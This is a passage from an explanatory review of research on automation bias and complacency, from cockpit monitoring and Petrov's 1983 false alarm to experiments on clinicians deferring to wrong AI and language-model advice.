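*Check the box!* (2023) reports such a test, in which people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI system. The experimenters told one group that they were responsible for the decision, warned another that the system could make errors, and gave a control group neither instruction. On the first task, the group told they were responsible spent an average of 55 seconds on the detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group and 74 in the group warned about errors. These figures give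 little sign of a large effect of responsibility, but times varied so widely within each group of about 30 people that the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Mosier and her colleagues had found fewer errors among pilots who felt accountable, but those pilots may already have been more careful people.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting?

People may defer to an automated aid because they use it as a shortcut and never look at the contrary evidence, or because they see it as an authority and discount the contrary evidence after looking. Skitka ran three scenario studies to find out which happens. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting readings, then chose which to follow. The text gave both readings and the reliability of each source, so every student would see the contrary evidence. If people discount gauges in favour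 of computers, the students should still have sided with the computer.

| Scenario | Students | What the computer and gauges disagreed about | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | Which of two engines to shut down | 0.01 |
| Car | 69 | Whether to stop because the engine was overheating | −0.01 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | Whether to shut down the reactor | 0.04 |

Each choice counted as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Both sources were equally reliable across all the choices, so an average near zero means the students as a group favored neither.

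In the aircraft scenario, the pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which source to follow 18 times. The choices varied in how reliable each source was and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Students mostly followed the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference. Individual students differed, however. One of the two most common scores corresponds to following the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices, and the other to following the gauges in about 12.

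The car and nuclear scenarios also tested whether people follow instructions because they prefer doing something to doing nothing. For half the students, the computer reported a problem and the gauges showed nothing wrong; for the other half, it was the reverse. In the nuclear scenario, students shut the reactor down in slightly over two-thirds of cases, whether the computer or the gauges indicated the problem. In the car scenario, they tended to stop if the neighbourhood was safe, but had no clear preference if it was dangerous.

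Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, since students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But doing so can be sensible. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Few people would leave a reactor running at those odds. The chance would be lower if reactors seldom overheat, but the students had no information about how often they do.

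A preference for action may explain some commission errors. The aid in Skitka's flight experiment always prompted students to act, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. The same preference may also have influenced the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

Skitka concluded that commission errors, like omission errors, happen mainly because people don't look at the other evidence. She found this encouraging because designers can make evidence easier to notice, whereas she thought it would be very hard to change how people weigh it. However, her scenarios gave students exact reliability figures, which operators seldom have, and no experience of working with the machine. A pilot who has seen a computer give the right answer a thousand times may trust it more than a student who has only read its reliability as a percentage.

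### Looking without seeing

People can also look at the right display and still miss the failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had people supervise a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. The results suggested that people followed wrong advice for three reasons. Some checked only part of the information, some saw that it contradicted the aid but discounted it, and some looked at it without taking it in. Skitka's scenarios could not reveal this last kind of error, because she made sure every student understood what both sources recommended.

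In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found something similar among professionals. They recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays of the autopilot's modes. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves. At other times they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

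The crew of Flight 007 could have shown either the weak or the strong form of automation bias. Degani suggests that a pilot may have mistaken the amber INS light for green. That pilot would have looked at the evidence but misread it, which does not quite fit either form. It is closer to the weak form, because he would not have known that anything contradicted his belief.

### When is checking worth the effort?

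The remaining explanation is that people avoid checking when the benefit seems too small for the time and effort it takes. If so, they should check more when checking is easy or a mistake would be serious. Lyell and Coiera's finding about answers that are complicated to check supports the prediction about ease. The medical students in the prescribing experiment often did not use the drug reference, but their mistakes could harm only an imaginary patient, so the experiment does not show how often they would check when a mistake would be serious.

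The rule for when the woman with the spelling checker should reread a letter can be written as an inequality. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *C* is the cost of a check that would reveal the error, then checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's software recommends a wrong dose once in 1,000 prescriptions and that a pharmacist's check costs $2. If a wrong dose of a mild painkiller does $100 worth of harm on average, the expected loss is 10 cents per prescription and the check isn't worth making. But the pharmacist should check every prescription for a cancer drug if a wrong dose does $50,000 worth of harm, because the expected loss is then $50.

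Someone who monitors a system over a long period has to decide how often to check it. Suppose that failures begin at random at a rate of *f* per hour, that each does harm *h* for every hour it goes unnoticed, and that each check takes effort *C*, measured in the same units as harm. Checking every *T* hours then takes *C*/*T* of effort per hour. On average, a failure begins halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours, so the expected harm per hour is *f* × *h* × *T*/2. The sum of effort and expected harm is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*f* × *h*)).

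For example, if a check costs $1, a failure occurs once per 1,000 hours and an undetected failure does $2,000 of harm per hour, the best interval between checks is one hour. If failures are four times rarer, it is two hours. A person who checks a more reliable system less often may therefore be right to do so. But someone who checks once an hour will still miss, on average, five out of six failures that correct themselves after ten minutes.

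Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who monitors at the optimal rate cannot look everywhere at once. To show that people are complacent, researchers must work out how often they should look and then show that they look less often. The objection applies to Skitka's flight experiment too. Nobody had told the students how to weigh missed gauges against better steering, so there was no exact optimum to compare them with. The objection has less force against their commission errors, since the aid's message indicated which gauge to check and when.

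Researchers have since tried to calculate the optimal monitoring strategy. Bagheri and Jamieson did so for a flight simulation with one automated task, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. When they applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But this group became more efficient over time, and one would expect the opposite if success had made them complacent. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This result differs from the formula above and presumably depends on how Bagheri and Jamieson defined the costs.

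Perfect monitoring would be the wrong standard for people who oversee automated systems. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for people.

Moray and Inagaki's objection does little to defend the crew of Flight 007. The manuals required position comparisons that would have taken seconds or minutes on a quiet flight with hundreds of lives at stake. If the crew skipped them, no plausible weighing of the time against the risk would make that the optimal rate of checking. If they made the comparisons but failed to take in the numbers, the fault was in how they checked, which a formula for how often to check does not cover.

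### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some critics reject the whole concept. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use complacency as their main example of an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They say these ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into parts researchers can measure. For example, an investigator who says a crew failed to check their position because they were complacent is describing the same fact twice if his only evidence of complacency is that they failed to check.

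Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that nobody can refute explanations of this kind. If a crew is judged complacent whenever it misses a failure and never when it catches one, no accident could count against the theory. They add that people apply these ideas to situations they were never meant for. An example would be applying results from half-hour laboratory sessions to all-night ocean flights. They would rather have researchers study how people perform than infer uncertain states of mind. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticize their field more broadly for treating people as components of a work system.

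According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), definitions of complacency generally require that people monitor less than they should and that failures result. But researchers have often measured it only by whether people missed a failure or were slow to detect it. Using complacency measured this way to explain why people miss failures is circular.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 to this article and an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which the critics had also dismissed as folk concepts. They argued that researchers can measure all three separately from performance, through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and can use them to make falsifiable predictions.

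Complacency can meet the same standard if researchers measure monitoring directly, by recording how often people look at a display and testing whether those who look less miss more. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* instead uses a computer simulation of an operator. The paper acknowledges that strong psychological theory had been missing, but the simulation reproduces several known findings, including better monitoring when operators periodically take back control. Such a model can fail to match the data, which answers the objection that claims about complacency can't be refuted, though matching results that were already known is a fairly easy test.

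Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore stronger against accident reports than against careful experiments, and it applies to automation bias as well. Calling the crew of Flight 007 complacent or biased only repeats that they did not notice the error, unless it comes with a claim about the cause, such as their many earlier crossings without trouble.

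## When do operators trust a system, and when do they doubt it?

A pilot may rely too much on his navigation computer, seldom checking it, yet ignore a warning horn that has sounded too often. A general readiness to trust machines cannot explain both behaviors, so researchers have looked for the conditions under which people accept or reject a system's output.

### Reliability, real and perceived

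In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens plots people's trust in a system against its reliability. Trust on the diagonal is calibrated, meaning it matches the system's reliability. People above the diagonal trust the system more than they should and stop checking it, while those below it ignore the system or turn it off.

Operators are sometimes right to turn an aid off. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Yet they often keep using a poor aid because it leaves them more attention for other work. The same paper notes that people tend to underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. The students in Skitka's study also underestimated their aid's reliability, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Wickens notes that trust and reliance are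 often only weakly correlated.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely more on an aid with a better reputation. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds, respondents gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the description changed only how reliable the adviser seemed.

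The better description made people change their answers only 1.7 percentage points more often when the adviser was an AI system. On average, they changed 23% of their answers after advice of any kind. The description made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. But reading a sentence in a survey is very different from working with a system, so this experiment provides little evidence about operators who have used one for years.

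### The first failure

Experience can mislead people too. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 100 times has a 90% chance of never having seen it fail. Wickens uses the term "black swan" for the first failure such a person sees, meaning an event so rare that people do not expect it to happen to them.

Once people have seen a failure, they may trust the system too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus payment on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when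 they had seen it do better than the person.

People who had not seen the model's mistakes were more willing to use it, so these participants did not simply dislike algorithms. Forecasts of this kind are nearly always a little wrong, and anyone who watched the model therefore saw it err repeatedly. People who use a navigation system that fails once in several years rarely see it make a mistake. This difference may be why researchers find algorithm aversion among people who use forecasting models and complacency among people who supervise autopilots.

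Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment.

### False alarms and missed alarms

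A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is, and the two failures affect people differently. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes research that separates compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance in the narrow sense (taking silence as a sign that all is well). False alarms mainly weaken compliance. A night guard who has answered twenty false fire alarms may stop getting up when the bell rings, but still assume that there is no fire when it doesn't.

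Designers often accept false alarms so that a system misses less. For example, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examines software that searches sonar images for underwater mines. Such software flags doubtful objects freely to reduce the risk of missing a mine.

If mines are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 images in 1,000 show a mine, and that the software flags 9 of those 10 but also flags one in ten of the other 990. Of its 108 flags, 99 will be false, so an operator who expects the next flag to be false will be right about 92% of the time. But if she starts dismissing flags without looking, she will miss mines that the software has found. This is disuse, and Wickens calls its cause the "cry wolf" effect. She has good reason to doubt each flag but not to skip checking it, because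 checking takes seconds and a missed mine can sink a ship.

Knocton and colleagues had people search sonar images without the software, then with it at a lower and a higher rate of false alarms. They told only one group that the rate had changed. The rate also significantly affected the group that wasn't told, so people seem to adjust to an alarm's record even when no one describes it to them.

For Flight 007, the absence of an alarm mattered more than any alarm, and a history of false alarms would probably not have made the crew more suspicious when no alarm sounded.

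### Workload and difficulty

People also rely on a system more when they cannot manage without it. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants turned to unreliable automatic control when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. However, overloaded operators are more likely to stop using an automated system if it makes a mistake that adds to their problems. Wickens adds that people will ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves.

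In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the later rounds were harder, with less time and more of each aircraft hidden. People changed their answers more often in these rounds than in the earlier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI system and about 4 points when it came from a human analyst. Difficulty seems to make people more willing to take advice from either source. Some of the change may be due to tiredness or practice, since the harder rounds always came last. Where a decisive feature was completely hidden, respondents could not have checked the advice, so accepting it was not automation bias.

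### Confidence in one's own skill

John Lee and Neville Moray used the pasteurisation plant to study why people with the same automation use it differently. They proposed that operators leave the work to the machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and otherwise do it by hand. A nervous beginner may therefore use a controller that an experienced operator switches off, even if both trust it equally.

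Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this account. Before the main task, respondents practised identifying five aircraft and learned how many they got right. Those who got none right later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI system, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

The comparison leads to good decisions only if people judge both themselves and the machine accurately. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies of alarm systems find that people do more of the work themselves than they should. As a result, a person using an alarm system often detects problems less accurately than the system would alone. People can also rely on a system too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues, who found that people often blame themselves for mistakes made with a poor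 AI system, lose confidence and then rely on the system even more.

### Does expertise help?

Studies of expertise disagree partly because they measure different kinds of it. A radiologist may be skilled at reading X-rays, know how AI systems work, or have long experience with one system. Skill at reading X-rays gives her a better chance of spotting a wrong answer, but long experience with a reliable system may make her less likely to look for one. This may be why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias among experts too.

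Horowitz and Kahn were interested mainly in how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They gave each respondent a score based on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Their statistical model predicted that people with the lowest score would change their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top.

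The fall at the top of the scale is less impressive than it looks, because the scale runs from 0 to 1 and nobody scored above 0.86. The model's published coefficients predict that a person who scored 0.86 would change about 19% of answers, almost the same as someone who scored zero. The figures also combine changes that followed good advice with those that followed bad advice, so a lower rate does not by itself show better judgment.

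A separate result more clearly supports the value of knowing about AI. When people who had done badly in the practice rounds changed their answers after AI advice, the changes were right about half the time for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70% of the time for those who knew a lot.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same aircraft task to compare future army officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took part for a small amount of course credit. The paper compared them with 702 people from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

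The public followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%), but these totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates of following it were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

The paper suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but people in the study who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets were also all at one American institution, while the public came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were much better at the task too, averaging 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, the public did little better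 than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The paper reports that people rejected correct advice far more often, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These figures are probably too high. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the figures imply that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The paper seems to have counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, even when the person was already right and the advice agreed. Without these cases the gap would be much smaller, and the published totals do not show whether any gap would remain.

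Even if people in this experiment did reject good advice more often, that would not contradict the findings from cockpits. The respondents had to answer before they saw the advice, so accepting it meant admitting a mistake. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine saw the false fire warning first and had no earlier diagnosis to defend. Pilots also have years of experience with equipment that nearly always works, whereas the respondents knew their adviser only from a one-sentence description.

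The aircraft task could not produce omission errors, because respondents had no chance to catch something the adviser had missed. The crew of Flight 007 had to notice, without any prompt, that something was wrong, rather than choose between their own estimate and the computer's.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Less than four weeks after the loss of Flight 007, a Soviet officer had to decide whether to believe an automated warning of nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate warnings from satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported the launch of an American missile. It then reported four more, but Petrov judged the alarm false.

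Sunlight most likely caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were lined up at that moment. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were designed to detect missiles' hot exhaust.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He understood that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview he gave to The Washington Post. The Soviet Union had brought the system into service only that year. The magazine calls his decision largely a guess, made less than five minutes after the alarm began, and quotes him describing "a funny feeling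 in my gut".

Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack, but this can't have helped Petrov much within five minutes. Forden and colleagues explain that the radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov may have remembered a later reassurance as one of his original reasons, much as the pilots in the fire-warning experiment remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

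The evidence suggests that Petrov's role was less decisive than the popular story makes it. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. But Peace Magazine says an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, and Forden and colleagues think officers there may have been calling him for more information. He seems to have told them the alarm was false, which was the judgment his post required.

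Petrov also did not have the authority to launch missiles. If he had called the alarm real, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation. Forden and colleagues report that, according to Russian experts, Russia's doctrine for launching under attack requires detecting a massive strike. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but nobody knows whether a different one would have led to war.

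### When is it right to doubt an alarm?

Petrov's reasoning can be written as a rule of probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm sounds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is none. The posterior odds are the odds of an attack given the evidence.

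Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an American attack on a given night were 1 to 100,000. The satellites would detect a real attack 90% of the time, and the new system gave a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, so the odds of an attack after an alarm are 900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 111. The alarm has multiplied the odds of an attack by 900, but it is still probably false.

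The number of missiles is further evidence. If a real attack had a 2% chance of appearing as only a few missiles, and a false alarm had a 50% chance of doing so, the likelihood ratio would be 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04. This would lower the odds of a real attack to about 1 to 2,800.

The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. In the table, a proven system gives a false alarm once in 100,000 nights, and a report of hundreds of missiles is nine times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm.

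| Situation | Prior odds | Ratio for the alarm | Ratio for the number of missiles | Posterior odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system, five missiles | 1 to 100,000 | 900 | 0.04 | 1 to 2,800 |
| Proven system, five missiles | 1 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.04 | 1 to 28 |
| Proven system, hundreds of missiles | 1 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 9 | 8 to 1 |
| New system, hundreds of missiles, in a severe crisis | 1 to 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 8 to 1 |

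An officer who dismissed the alarm in either of the last two situations would probably be wrong. He should look for other evidence, as American officers did in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike. Their satellites' raw data showed no launches. If satellites would miss such a strike only 1% of the time, that evidence alone changes the odds from 8 to 1 for an attack to about 12 to 1 against it.

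This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Petrov would have been wrong to treat the five reported launches as five independent alarms and multiply by 900 for each, because the same sunlight could have caused them all. The autopilot's position check on the *Royal Majesty* failed for a similar reason.

The right response to a warning depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the odds that the warning is true. A pilot who hears a warning that he is about to hit a mountain should climb even if the odds are 10 to 1 that it is false, because an unnecessary climb does little harm. A government might rightly hold back from nuclear retaliation even if the odds are 8 to 1 that it is under attack, because a mistake would kill millions.

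### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Petrov is famous because the alarm was false. If the United States had started a war with five missiles, historians might now cite him as an officer who ignored his instruments, even though his reasons would have been just as good. People don't treat the crew of the *Vincennes* as an example of healthy doubt, although they also put their own judgment ahead of a machine's output.

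Accident reports make relying on automation look more dangerous than it is, because investigators study crews who relied on it and crashed but have no occasion to study those who relied on it just as heavily and landed safely. Someone who knew only the cases of Petrov and Flight 007 would conclude that it is always wiser to doubt automation. It would be fairer to collect all warnings of a certain kind from an airline's flight data, whatever happened next, and count how often crews wrongly followed them and how often they wrongly ignored them.

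Nobody can tell from the record how often officers would dismiss a real warning of nuclear attack, because every such warning so far has been false. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes an American case in which a faulty computer chip made random numbers of attacking missiles appear on the displays.

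## Do people defer to AI advice in the same way?

A cockpit fire warning signals one condition, which a pilot can check against other instruments. An AI system that advises a doctor gives a judgement, such as the most likely diagnosis, often with reasons. Research on older decision aids suggests that this difference affects how much people defer. Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis.

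Fluent explanations may make people defer more. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes their advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

An AI system's errors are also harder to predict than a gauge's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe leading systems that do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones, so a doctor who has seen a system identify a rare disease can't assume that it will recognise a common one. A radiologist may also have only her own reading of the same X-ray to check the system against, whereas Skitka's students had a gauge that was always right. Most of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable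 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that found automation bias asked people to predict an outcome, which nobody can verify at the time.

### Why people agree with a wrong answer

If an AI system marks a harmless shadow on an X-ray as a tumour and the radiologist agrees, automation bias is only one possible explanation, and each explanation requires a different test.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test for it |
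|---|---|---|
| Simple error | She would have called it a tumour anyway | Have her read the same X-ray without the AI |
| Anchoring | The first opinion she saw pulled hers towards it, whoever gave it | Give other radiologists the same opinion from a colleague |
| Justified reliance | She had good reason to think the AI was the better judge, and this time it was wrong | Compare the AI's record with hers |
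| Automation bias | She let the AI's answer replace a check she should have made, or dismissed what she saw because it came from the machine | Record what she looked at and how she weighed it |

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to shift towards a first number or opinion, even an arbitrary one. Some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias. But if a colleague's wrong opinion would have swayed the radiologist just as much, her mistake has little to do with automation.

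The 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were always right, to build up the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The very large falls in accuracy are differences between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so they do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. The experiment also had no group that received the same suggestions from a human.

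### Pathologists who gave up a correct answer

Later experiments recorded experts' judgements without the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a correct estimate after seeing a correct one from the AI.

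By that measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were more accurate on average with its help. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

The 38 harmful changes need not all be automation bias, because people who combine two numbers often take something like a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

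Here *w* is the weight a person gives the AI, which the study put at about 0.44. With that weight, an expert who first thought 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%. That crosses the 25% line, so she would add one to the count, even though she neither ignored the image nor adopted the AI's answer. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best policy is to give each a weight of 0.5.

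Some experts would also have crossed the line without any AI. Estimates of this kind vary widely, and nobody repeated the task unaided, so the study did not measure how much a person's answers shift over two weeks without advice. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so the weight of 0.44 does not show whether the experts responded to a machine or simply to another number.

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They made harmful changes equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. The weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly.

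A trial of an AI system for lung pathology comes closer to isolating deference. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed cases with and without the system, making 5,264 diagnoses with its help. The system was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer 93 times. In only 12 of those 93 cases had the pathologist given up a correct diagnosis, since in the other 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

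Twelve in 5,264 is a small share partly because pathologists had few chances to give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the system. The system was wrong in 120 cases, and pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of them. They therefore gave up the correct diagnosis in at least 31% of the cases where they had been right and the system was wrong. In some of these cases, they may have changed their minds because they were reading the same material again.

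Ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem. With the system's help, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong alone, but 460 of their final diagnoses were still wrong. The system was wrong only 120 times, so it must have been right in at least 340 of those 460 cases.

### Language-model advice to doctors

Early trials of language models also found that doctors gained less from them than they might have. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom had access to GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. Their diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of physicians using the usual reference sources. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians with access wrote their own questions and may have received worse answers than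 the researchers did, so they had not necessarily rejected good advice.

Later trials were more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care in one trial, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether doctors saw it before or after forming their own opinion. The benefit therefore did not depend on doctors seeing the advice first, as it might if anchoring were the only influence. But average accuracy does not show how doctors in each group responded when the advice was wrong. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

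*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested the effect of wrong advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

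Physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the gap combines two effects. Wrong advice may have led some physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone, while others missed the help that the error-free group received. The course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

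Two other experiments did compare wrong advice with a baseline, and in both it reduced accuracy. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* describes one in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another, with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice helped greatly but wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline.

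In the most informative of these experiments, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

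According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23. In the other six, physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had agreed with, which must be a different kind of mistake.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases. Those who thought that no source supported it gave up their own in only 2 of 25.

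These physicians looked at the evidence, as the experiment required, and it misled them. Their behavior fits neither form of automation bias well, since they checked the evidence and did not think they were overruling it. The check was weak because CORA had chosen the sources, so they provided little independent evidence about its answer. Still, the physicians' ratings may not have caused their decisions. Someone already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

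Much of their reliance was also justified. The same counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by copying its every answer than the 82.6% they achieved. If they had always known whether their own answer or CORA's was right, they would have reached 94%. As in the lung trial, they made more errors by keeping wrong answers when CORA was right (61 cases) than by giving up right answers when CORA was wrong (17 cases).

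Knowing the subject probably helps people make that choice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation study of breast imaging, found that more radiological training markedly protected against automation bias. But most of this evidence comes from written cases. Few randomised studies have tested advice that arrives while a doctor is still questioning a patient, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

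AI systems can also mislead people when they withhold predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. Withholding them reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition.

### Reviewing an AI system's work

People increasingly review work that an AI system has already done instead of asking it for advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. They had to say whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and they measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

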